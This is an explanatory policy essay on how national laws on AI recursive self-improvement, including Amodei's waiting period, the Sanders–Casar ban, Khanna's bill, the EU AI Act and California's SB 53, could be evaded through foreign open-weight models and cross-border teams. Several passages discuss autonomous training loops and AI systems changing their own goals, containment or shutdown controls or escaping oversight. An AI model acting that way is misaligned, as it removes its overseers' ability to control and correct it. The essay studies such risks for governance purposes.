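# Foreign open-weight models and cross-border research as gaps in national rules on AI self-improvement

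## The argument that national rules leave gaps

Recursive self-improvement is the repeated use of AI systems to build better AI systems, each of which helps to build the next. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, describes the full form, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human doing any of the work. Anthropic says "we are not there yet", although its engineers hand a growing share of development to the models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that this help had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that if unchecked it "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

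In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) included a speed limit on self-improvement among his principles for American legislation. Anthropic has meanwhile promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Such a law would be one country's law, but the models, chips and researchers needed for self-improvement are spread across many countries. A common objection is therefore that a single country's rule would miss much of what it is meant to cover. People use this objection to support opposite policies, so this section examines it after defining a few technical terms.

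### Weights, training and loops

Training a language model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*.

The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. Customers use the models over the internet, so the company can refuse a request or quickly change its safeguards. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, investigated a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so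 Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually without the training data or the code behind them. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) stress in *Beyond DeepSeek* that people can run such a model outside the developer's own app or programming interface and adapt it to uses the developer never planned. Three days after launching Kimi K3, for example, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions, but it still planned to publish the model's weights within the week (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publication would let anyone with enough computing capacity run the model without relying on Moonshot's. A developer also cannot take back a release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that others can copy and redistribute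 published weights indefinitely, and can remove the built-in safeguards with little money or effort.

Developers train models in two broad stages. In pretraining, they build a model from scratch, mainly by teaching it to continue passages from an enormous body of text. Post-training is all later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions or repair software. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) gives the example of Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, which skipped pretraining by using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model.

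Adapting a downloaded model costs far less than making one, but improving it substantially can still be expensive. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026, while pretraining's share would fall from 67 per cent to 7. A group that downloads a model gets the pretraining for free, but to improve the model much further it must pay for post-training, the stage expected to use most of the leading companies' computing power.

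Successor training means using an earlier model to do part of the work of training a new or improved one. For example, a model might write ten thousand programming exercises and mark the answers, and its next version might train on the result. This is successor training even if engineers direct every step. It becomes an autonomous training loop when an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) also makes the decisions. The agent picks the exercises, starts the training run, tests the resulting model, keeps or discards it, and begins again, without a person approving each step. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, though this stated aim is evidence only of intent.

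### The argument in five premises

People who make the argument tend to state it in one sentence, but it has five premises. The fourth is meant to follow from the first three.

1. A state can enforce a rule only on persons, acts, equipment and markets within its reach.
2. Developers outside that reach publish capable weights.
3. Those weights, together with computing power that people can obtain, are enough for successor training that matters.
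4. So a national rule leaves a material part of the activity free.
5. Only measures that reach further can close the gap.

An invented case makes them easier to test. Five researchers, two in the United States, one in Canada and two in China, download the weights of a Chinese model and rent chips in a data centre in a fourth country. They let an agent post-train a successor there, checking on it occasionally, and then publish the new weights for anyone to download. None of them needs to have bad intentions; they might be academics who met at a conference. Now suppose that the United States forbids autonomous training loops without a licence.

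American authorities could presumably act against the two members on American soil, if the law covers individuals at all. They have no direct power over the other three or the data centre, so if the two Americans resign, the project carries on. This is close to a truism about jurisdiction. Özcan and colleagues describe a rough parallel in private law, recalling that Meta's open-weight models allegedly served Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it. A licence is weaker than a statute, but both depend on an authority that can get hold of the offender. The word "reach" in the first premise can be read broadly, however, because a state that controls chip exports or access to a large market can sometimes influence people it could never arrest.

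The evidence for the second premise is good. Hedlin (2026) noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Developers in other countries build on Chinese models. Meinhardt and colleagues found that 63 per cent of the new adapted models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on them. They also warn that the Chinese government's support for open release is not guaranteed to last. The premise describes a policy that Beijing and a dozen or so companies could change, though weights already released would remain available.

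Much more depends on the third premise, which is the least settled. In its favour, AI research is mostly software work, so a model that can program on its own can help to build its successor. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this point about programming, the field where Chinese models come closest to American ones. Computing power is harder to get. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The article also reports that new American rules make it far harder for Chinese companies to use advanced Nvidia chips in places such as Malaysia, though one consultant told Mint that middlemen might still lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. The three-country team would need far less computing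 power than a national industry does, and it is unclear whether its Chinese members would bring it under those rules.

The phrase "that matters" in the fourth premise is also ambiguous. On a loose reading, the premise is surely true, since a small team can turn a published model into one that is somewhat better at a particular task, but nobody proposes a law on self-improvement because of that. On a strict reading, the successor must come near the best existing models or be able to keep improving itself. The premise is then an empirical claim that could well be false for most people with a downloaded model and a rented cluster. Only the strict reading is alarming, so proving the loose one does not show that the dangerous part of the activity is unregulated.

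In the fifth premise, "reach further" covers more than treaties. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* presents American policy as a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of controls on chips and computing power, with a middle path as the likelier outcome. Both approaches reach beyond US borders, but only the transactional one needs Beijing's consent. Governments could also leave the gap open and prepare for the consequences. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues for this response to Chinese open models, on the grounds that trying to enforce a ban would be futile and governments should get ready for a world in which powerful models circulate without guardrails.

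### Two opposite conclusions

Some conclude from this that states must reach agreements with each other. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants the United States to seek a mutual deal on the pace of development and to back the offer with threats, since China will not sign anything that leaves it permanently in second place. The third step of Amodei's plan is global coordination, and he wants to keep export controls in force alongside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that managing misuse of published weights in particular is a shared international interest, because the risks spread across borders and cannot be reversed once a developer releases the weights. Chinese experts whom Qi (2026) interviewed for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the state-run Global Times, also asked for more coordination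 between major economies, but described the American debate as an attempt to contain China. The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss coordination, and President Trump spoke in November 2026 of "joint guardrails".

Others draw the opposite conclusion, that a state should not restrict its own developers. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to the Reuters report that Qi cites. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put America's lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes this remark to dispute the reasoning behind it.

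Johnson and Sacks' argument, however, depends on a rival overtaking in a race. A gap requires only that people carry on beyond the law's reach, and the three-country team would be an example even if every Chinese company permanently stayed a year behind. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, comes closer to the gap argument. He told Hall that once models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere, though he was thinking more of misuse and restrictions on access than of self-improvement. The newsletter issue *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem*, from the week of Kimi K3's launch, goes furthest, suggesting that open models might improve so relentlessly that they make safety precautions "hopeless and indeed counterproductive for American models". It also raises the possibility that China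 too will hold back once its models become truly dangerous.

Reluctance to go first exists in China as well as in Washington. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that China should not needlessly restrain its own AI sector and that development comes before everything, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Gao made an exception for systems that could overstep their design limits or change their own goals, and he did not base his argument on gaps in any country's law. Still, if each government waits because the other is unrestrained, neither acts, and an agreement would be worth something to both. The same premises therefore support negotiation as well as opposition to regulation. Amodei's position is between the two. Qian quotes his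 view that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have", which would let a country restrict its own developers for as long as it stays ahead.

### A gap is not yet a useless rule

The fourth premise leads to "do not regulate" only if the activity a rule misses is large or dangerous enough to defeat the rule's purpose. If the purpose is to ensure that nobody anywhere ever runs an autonomous training loop, the three-country team is enough to defeat it. Amodei's aim is more modest. He wants more time for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability, and thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A law that slowed only the best-equipped companies could still provide some of that time.

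An American rule might even slow some of the developers it doesn't cover. ChinaTalk reports an estimate that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. It argues that Chinese developers gain a great deal from following closely, because they learn from the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have proved and buy training material after its price has dropped. It estimates that without that help they would trail by about twice as many months as they do now. If this is right, a slower American frontier means that the models published in China next year will also be weaker than they would have been, and the three-country team will start from a weaker model. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. The estimates are rough, as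 the article admits, and evidence on how much Chinese labs gain from American outputs is scarce.

Calling a rule "counterproductive" is a stronger charge than calling it "useless" and needs more support, such as evidence that researchers and money would move to places without the rule, or that careful developers would lose ground to careless ones. Mowshowitz objects to treating each strong Chinese release as a reason for American companies to drop their precautions. He estimates that Kimi K3 was several months behind the best closed models, and the availability of a weaker model is a poor reason to remove the safeguards from a stronger one. Thorbecke, in the Bloomberg Opinion column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, rejects China as an excuse for American inaction and notes that Beijing's own AI safety framework of September 2026 warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI.

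The pessimists have one argument about self-improvement that does not apply to other AI rules. A team that relies on the leader's advances slows down when the leader does, but a team with a good enough autonomous training loop could keep making progress on its own. This argument depends on the strict reading of the third premise, that published weights and rented chips can sustain such a loop.

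## What the proposed national rules would forbid

As of early December 2026, no country appears to forbid autonomous successor training as such. The closest proposals are American, and none is law. They range from a waiting period to a ban backed by prison terms. They also differ widely in whom they would bind, and some would not apply to the three-country team even if all five of its members lived in California.

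### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei published his outline on 30 November 2026 as an essay of principles, not bill text. He accepts that AI will help with development, but wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models (the most capable models of their time) for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The law would apply only to frontier companies.

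The wait would give people time to examine a model before it helps build another. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait runs from the end of training and covers only models that advance the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During the wait, which no outside authority enforces, staff may use a new model for security and safety research once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The Straits Times reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and says the company may lengthen the wait.

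A waiting period of *w* days before each model can help build its successor would limit a chain of such models to 365/*w* new models a year, or about 26 for a 14-day wait, six for 60 days and four for 90. Training also takes time, so the real numbers would be lower, and at today's pace a 14-day wait would probably delay a company little. The rule would not limit how much each model improves on the last, and older models could go on helping during the wait. Its effect would also depend on how a law defined a much more capable model, since a company that advanced in small steps might never trigger the wait.

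Two other parts of the outline would let regulators block the training or internal use of a model if it posed an unacceptable risk, or if it passed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers capability levels to a cap on computing power, but proposes no figures for them. Diario TI's account mentions no penalties either, though he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. The account also contains nothing specific on published weights. For China, he relies on chip export controls and limits on remote access to data centres.

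An American law imposing the waiting period would not need other countries' agreement, but it would leave foreign developers free to carry on. In June, by contrast, Anthropic favoured a pause only if well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. The Council on Foreign Relations called that an extremely complex form of arms control.

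Several critics think the outline is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. That addresses the fear of a self-improvement loop getting out of control within days, but not Yoon's concern about faster progress, because companies could still make large gains between waits.

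Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case approval would officially endorse dangerous work. This objection is stronger against the powers to block individual models than against the waiting period, because an agency can enforce a fixed number of days without predicting what a model will do. The agency would still have to decide which models are advanced enough to qualify.

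Others doubt that Anthropic means it. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI pointed out that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would override some state AI laws and narrow the government's power to block dangerous models. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had replied to earlier criticism that the draft did not include everything the company wants, and that some ideas, including those on pacing, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into policy language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes this reply and finds it inadequate, because a company that circulates a draft is telling Congress what it would accept. In his November essay, Amodei opposed broad federal override of state laws and promised to make his principles a priority. A bill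 that Anthropic publicly supported would be better evidence of its intentions than either side's account of its motives.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the opposite complaint. He said that the plan gives regulators a kill switch while nobody checks the regulators, and that companies with large legal teams get to write the rules aimed at them. Amodei's plan exempts smaller firms from the cost of compliance, and he wants officials to follow clear procedures when they block a model, but neither measure prevents the largest companies from influencing the rules.

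### The ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes systems that someone could easily modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. This matters for open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can modify them.

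Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Del Schlangen, who criticized the bill in Reason, found that the term appears only once in the text, without a definition. The bill instead targets self-improvement indirectly, by listing six "precursor" traits, features that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

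As Schlangen reads the proposed rules, they would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and would count internal use as deployment. Having such a system would be an offence even if nobody had let it run a training loop. A person in the United States could therefore break the law just by keeping a copy of the weights, whether the developer was American or Chinese. The rules would cover the two American-based members of the three-country team if their model had such a trait, but not the other three members.

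A temporary pause would accompany the permanent ban. Under the House bill, it would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. The pause would therefore apply even to a small team fine-tuning a downloaded model above the threshold.

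The threshold would not cover every capable model. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times the number of weights it uses for each fragment of text, times the number of fragments it is trained on. A model that used 40 billion weights on each of 15 trillion fragments would need about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the threshold. The team could post-train that model during the pause, unless it had one of the forbidden traits.

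After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from the industry for 10 years. Companies could face what the sponsors' summary calls a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. The summary mentions no exemption for open weights. It lists international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls as the means of dealing with developers abroad.

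Sanders argues that it would be irresponsible to let companies continue when their own leaders admit they are losing control. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed his bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. When they introduced it, the sponsors said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which sounds very much like the first forbidden trait. He also objects that criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the computing threshold does exclude smaller ones from the pause, but Schlangen mentions no such threshold for the forbidden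 traits. The sponsors may intend to outlaw AI already in use. In Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar promises that the bill would "immediately halt" several dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. Still, a legislator who wanted to forbid only autonomous loops would need a narrower bill.

The objection closest to the gap argument is that the United States should not impose a domestic pause without an international agreement. Casar acknowledged this objection and replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. His reply is a good argument for binding rules, but it does not explain what a domestic pause would achieve if foreign developers carried on. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the new department to work with the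 State Department towards agreements banning superintelligence, though the American pause would not wait for those agreements.

### Khanna's licensing plan

In late September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC a summary of his planned Human Control Over AI Act, as Stan (2026) reported in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity.

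The new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and would license training and deployment. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. The summary, as Stan reports it, sets no computing threshold and contains nothing on open weights. It also leaves unclear whether the ban would apply to a university group or to a foreign company that serves American customers. For China and other adversaries, the bill would ask the administration to pursue enforceable agreements and targeted export controls.

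Khanna's reason is loss of control. *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that, in a video reply to Amodei's first essay, he called for a ban on AI that can improve itself until it exceeds human ability. He also faulted Amodei for leaving this out. Amodei has since proposed the waiting period, but his rule would let a company use its new model once that period ended, whereas Khanna's would require approval first.

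Some of the disagreement arises because few of the details have been worked out. Twelve days before Amodei's second essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, and that policymakers might therefore rush to adopt a flawed version. The waiting period at least specifies an act and a number of days, while Khanna's summary leaves more to the agency, including what counts as recursive self-improvement in a company where engineers and models share the work.

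### A bill that would only measure

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would not forbid anything. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. Federal pre-release tests would have to cover that ability, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a press release from Whitesides's office.

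Evaluators could also ask companies for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work the systems finish without human review. That share roughly distinguishes an autonomous training loop from ordinary automation. The sponsors argue that the public often never sees the most advanced systems, and that Washington is "flying blind" on how fast companies are handing research over to these systems.

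The new powers would operate through testing agreements between companies and the government. Developers without such an agreement would not have to report anything. This would include the three-country team and presumably most Chinese companies. The release mentions no penalties and no provision on open weights. The bill could still help a stricter law work, because an agency that sets capability thresholds, as Amodei proposes, needs measurements to base them on.

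### Laws already on the books

The European Union's AI Act has the widest geographical scope of the existing laws relevant to AI self-improvement. It applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. These providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

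None of this prohibits successor training. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but impose no duties, list "training other models" among the possible risks. The Act generally excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. But a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if it learns this during training.

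Developers who publish a model under a free and open licence, with its weights and information about its design and use, need not supply the usual technical documentation. They must still provide the copyright policy and the data summary, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, people who modify someone else's model generally take on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The three-country team would probably use less than that and have no obligations, even if it published its successor in Europe.

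California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold for a frontier model, more than 10^26 operations, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally escapes oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use and report serious incidents. Each violation can carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The law's definition of a developer is not limited to American companies, and the law does not exempt open-weight models. However, it allows a company to run an autonomous training loop if the company follows its own plan.

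Mowshowitz doubts that such plans constrain companies much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its own separate policy, which he takes as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". Amodei proposes independent audits, which might help, though Mowshowitz asks who would do the auditing and judge whether a plan is good enough.

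New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports from large developers, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has a frontier AI law, SB 315. China's export catalogue covers technology transfers abroad, not domestic training.

### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, as Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, wants a pause, regulation and the ban to top the party's agenda from the first day. But the pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

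They may bring back a narrower bill. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). According to Schlangen, he later said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" covering only RSI might even attract Republican support.

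President Trump can veto any of these proposals, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release, which conflicts with the approvals that Khanna, Sanders and Casar want. A waiting period before internal research use might be easier to reconcile with the order, because it is not a release licence. When asked on the podcast how a ban on self-improvement would work, Casar referred to the September bill, so a narrower version would still need to define what it forbids.

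## Rules that bind developers and rules that bind activities

Amodei's waiting period would not apply to anyone on the three-country team, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could apply to the two members based in the United States. This is largely because the waiting period binds specified developers, while the Act prohibits an activity regardless of who carries it out.

### Four ways to write the rule

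A developer-based rule puts duties on a defined class of companies or persons. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour this design in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Once a company qualifies, the law can regulate the company's operations as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and vets its staff.

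An activity-based rule attaches a duty to a defined act, whoever performs it, as drink-driving laws do. A British example is the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. The bill would make it a crime for any person, whether an individual or a large company, to pursue AI research that AI systems carry out with "material autonomy". The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. The government will not back it (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*), and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. The draft is still useful here because it defines the forbidden research in more detail than the American proposals do.

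Financial regulators have faced the same choice for years. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) call a measure, such as an operating standard for payment services, activity-based if it constrains one activity regardless of what else the firm does. They call a measure, such as a bank's minimum capital requirement, entity-based if it constrains a combination of activities within a firm.

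Computing power and market access can also trigger a law, but they determine when a duty begins, not who owes it. A compute-triggered rule applies once training passes a set number of operations, such as the European Union's threshold of 10^25. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the reasons for this approach: computing power is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Computing power also used to predict a model's abilities quite well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could track the chips and energy that large training runs needed and roughly foresee what the resulting model could do, but this depended on scale being the main source of progress.

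Ball and Ramakrishnan think the measure is already failing. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many larger models in mathematics and programming although it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. They also raise a problem specific to self-improvement. A model above the threshold might discover a more efficient design, which its developer could use to train a successor below the threshold. The law would need to specify whether the successor is covered because the first model was, and how much human help would change that.

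Repeated post-training raises a similar question. Suppose a downloaded model needed 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train, and each round of a loop adds 5 × 10^22. The model would reach 10^25 operations after 128 rounds if the law counts all the computation used to train it and its predecessors, but would never reach that total if the law counts each round separately.

Market-triggered rules, which include most of the EU's AI Act, apply when someone offers a model in a territory. They work well for risks to customers but poorly for self-improvement, because a company can run the whole self-improvement loop before it sells anything and might keep the best model for its own use.

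### How a state claims reach

None of these designs settles how far a law applies abroad. International law separates the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to legislate about events abroad, but held that they may not exercise their power on another state's territory without permission. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that a federal statute is presumed to apply only within the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise, so a federal ban on autonomous loops that did not mention foreign conduct would probably not apply abroad.

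Legislators can use six kinds of link to claim more:

- **Place of the act.** This is the least controversial link. It becomes difficult when people in several countries share the work. ControlAI's draft treats an activity as British if "a substantial part" of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom, and excludes anything done wholly abroad.
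- **Seat of the company.** A state may regulate companies formed under its law. A foreign subsidiary is usually a separate company with a nationality of its own. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice treated a company incorporated in Canada as Canadian although most of its shareholders were Belgian.
- **Nationality of the person.** A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025) would forbid "United States persons" to advance AI capabilities within China. A bill before the UK Parliament on support for designated hostile bodies would similarly cover conduct wholly abroad only if the person has specified ties to the United Kingdom.
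- **Location or origin of the equipment.** A state can inspect a data centre on its own soil. It can also attach conditions to technology that leaves the country. Hawley's bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), would ban the re-export of American AI technology to China and its transfer within China, as well as the original export.
- **Sale or use in the market.** The EU's AI Act relies on this link, and supply can count even if it is free, provided that it is part of a commercial activity.
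- **Effects on the territory.** In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, an American appeals court applied antitrust law to agreements that foreign companies had made abroad, on the ground that such agreements were illegal if the parties meant to affect American imports and did affect them. An autonomous loop in Shenzhen might one day harm Americans, but until it did, a prosecutor relying on effects would have little to show a court.

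A state can claim broad jurisdiction and still have little power to enforce it. The market link is unusual because a state can enforce it without help from the company's home government, by barring the company from its market.

### Six cases

Suppose the United States passes four laws against unlicensed autonomous training loops, one of each type. The developer-based law binds companies based in the United States that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, along with their subsidiaries. The activity-based law binds anyone who carries out a substantial part of a loop in the United States. The compute-triggered law does the same, but only for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The market-triggered law binds anyone who commercially offers Americans a model made in an unlicensed loop. The table shows whom each law would bind.

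| Case | Developer-based | Activity-based | Compute-triggered | Market-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory trains a successor in China and publishes it | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The laboratory, if free publication counts as a commercial offer |
| A small American company post-trains the downloaded model in a loop | Nobody | The company and the staff who run the loop | The same people, if the model is above the threshold | The company, once it sells the successor |
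| A Chinese company does so on chips rented in Malaysia | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The company, once it offers Americans the successor |
| The three-country team | Nobody | The two members in the United States, if their share of the work is substantial | The same two, if the model is above the threshold | Probably nobody, since the team sells nothing |
| An American laboratory moves the loop to a foreign subsidiary | The parent and, on paper, the subsidiary | The parent and its staff, if they run a substantial part from home | The same, if the model is above the threshold | The group, once it sells the successor at home |
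| A website merely hosts the weights | Nobody | Nobody, since the site trains nothing | Nobody | Perhaps the site, if distribution counts as an offer |

To punish the Chinese laboratory, the United States would have to fine it, seize any property it has in the country or bar it from the market. The two countries have no extradition treaty, so its engineers would not face extradition while they stayed in China. A prosecutor could prove that the laboratory had published the model by downloading a copy, but would also have to show that the training was autonomous, and the records of that are in China. Unless the laboratory described its methods publicly, the case might fail for lack of evidence.

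The small American company would be easy to investigate and prosecute once somebody suspected it. A search warrant could produce the training logs, the agent's instructions and any record of human approval, and a court could punish both the company and the engineers. In the case of the Chinese company in Malaysia, American prosecutors would have to look for somebody else to charge, such as a supplier who broke export rules. They would need shipping and rental records, and proof that the supplier knew who the customer was.

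In the three-country case, the two members based in the United States could face charges. Their messages and code would be evidence of what they had done, but the training logs would be in the fourth country, and prosecutors would need its authorities' help to get them. Canada would normally extradite the member living there only if the conduct were also a serious crime under Canadian law. The two members in China would be as safe from prosecution as the laboratory's engineers.

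The American parent could not easily avoid responsibility by using a subsidiary, because somebody at headquarters presumably decided to move the work. ControlAI's draft lists what a court may consider when deciding who directed an activity, including funding decisions, the power to start or stop projects, and the allocation of staff and computing power. Board minutes and budgets would be the natural evidence. If the foreign staff ran the project on their own, only the developer-based law would bind the parent before the group sold the successor at home, because that law covers subsidiaries wherever they work.

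Whether the website has broken the law depends on how the offence is worded, since the files are publicly visible. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid acquiring and distributing the systems it covers as well as developing them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Under such a law, a prosecutor would have to show that the site's managers knew, or recklessly ignored, what the weights could do, and a conviction would remove only one copy.

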